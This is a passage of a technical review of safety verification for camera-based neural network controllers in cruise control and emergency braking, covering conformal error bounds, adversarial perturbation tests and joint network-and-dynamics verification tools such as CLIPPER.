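Conformal prediction offers a statistical alternative, using the network's errors on separate examples to set an error limit that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) applies it to cruise control from colour images. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) warns that such limits can make the final safety guarantee far too conservative. That paper lets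 the limit vary with the state of the system, which gave tighter guarantees in its test. The cruise-control study uses the same limit at every distance, although a network might estimate short distances more accurately than long ones.

The limits on the modelling errors also come from simulation. Doubling these small limits would raise the total effect on speed to 0.304 and invalidate the proof. The study also assumes that the car measures its own speed perfectly.

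### What the simulations can confirm

Wang and colleagues also ran the controller in Webots for more than 1,000 minutes and perturbed the images with the fast gradient sign method, the single-step predecessor of PGD.

| Perturbation per pixel | Distance error above 0.14 | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Never | None |
| 5/255 | Sometimes | None observed |
| 10/255 | Not reported | In about 17% of simulations |

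The existing certificate also limits the effect of the larger perturbations. A change of 10/255 can be made in five steps of 2/255 without leaving the input region, so it changes the estimate by at most 5 × 0.0568 = 0.284. A change of 5/255 takes three steps, which gives a limit of 0.170. Both limits exceed the tolerance even without the model error, so the safety proof does not extend to either perturbation size.

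The runs at 2/255 could have shown that a premise was false, but none did. However, the paper compares the errors only with 0.14, so an error between 0.1298 and 0.14 would have contradicted the premises without affecting the reported result. A single-step attack can also miss larger errors that PGD would find.

Random driving is unlikely to produce the worst case for the controller. The car reaches its highest possible speed only if the car ahead drives slowly for a long time and then fast for about seven seconds. The estimated distance must also be too short for most of that time and too long for the last 1.8 seconds. This may explain why errors above 0.14 at 5/255 led to no observed accidents.

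Safety depended on the perturbation limit, since the same network and controller became unsafe when the limit was five times larger, at 10/255. The test images also came from Webots, so none of the runs test whether the model error and modelling limits hold outside that simulator.

### Verifying the network and controller together

The cruise-control proof passes only one number, the error limit, from the network to the controller. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2023 summary that this separates the two analyses, so the network analysis can be done in advance. It has the same disadvantage as cutting a network into blocks. The error limit allows the estimate to jump from 0.13 too short to 0.13 too long between two images a tenth of a second apart, even if the network would never do this on such similar images.

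In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analyse the network and the system's motion together. Their tool, CLIPPER, joins successive control steps into one computation, propagates linear bounds through it, and uses branch and bound when the result is too loose. It verified a cruise-control benchmark in 0.5 seconds, while two tools based on mixed-integer programming took 12 and 111 seconds. The network in this benchmark is the controller, which has 100 ReLUs and receives exact positions and speeds, so the result does not cover camera input. The result also covers only five seconds from a narrow range of starting states, whereas a guarantee from an invariant set has no time limit. In these benchmarks, CLIPPER split only the ranges of the system's state, never a neuron, because most of the looseness came from the equations of motion.

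Cameras make joint verification much harder. Cai and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates an image for each distance, and they verified an emergency braking system on these images. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. When they bounded one control step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, because rounding the result to whole cells after every step lost too much information. They proved 2,669 cells safe by bounding three steps together. Simulations found unsafe runs in 3,463 others, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

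CLIPPER settled 1,116 of the undecided cells, but 1,105 of these needed no analysis of the network. The simulated car slows down even when the controller does not brake, so it is safe if it has enough room to stop by itself.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, then settled every cell. They proved 6,536 safe and found unsafe runs in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours on graphics processors. They proved 3,774 of the safe cells by working backward from a collision, which equals the 2,669 cells proved earlier plus CLIPPER's 1,105. A rough count from the benchmark's constants gives about 3,800 cells in which the car would stop without braking, so the proofs probably depend on the network's behaviour in only the other 2,760 or so safe cells.

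Joint verification includes the network's errors on the generated images, so it does not need a separate limit like 0.0730. But its guarantee applies to real driving only if the generated images are realistic enough. For a colour version of the benchmark, the same team built a more accurate image generator and settled over 80% of the cells. The generator's images still differed from held-out simulator images by about 30 brightness levels per pixel (root mean square), while the cruise-control certificate allows a change of only two levels.
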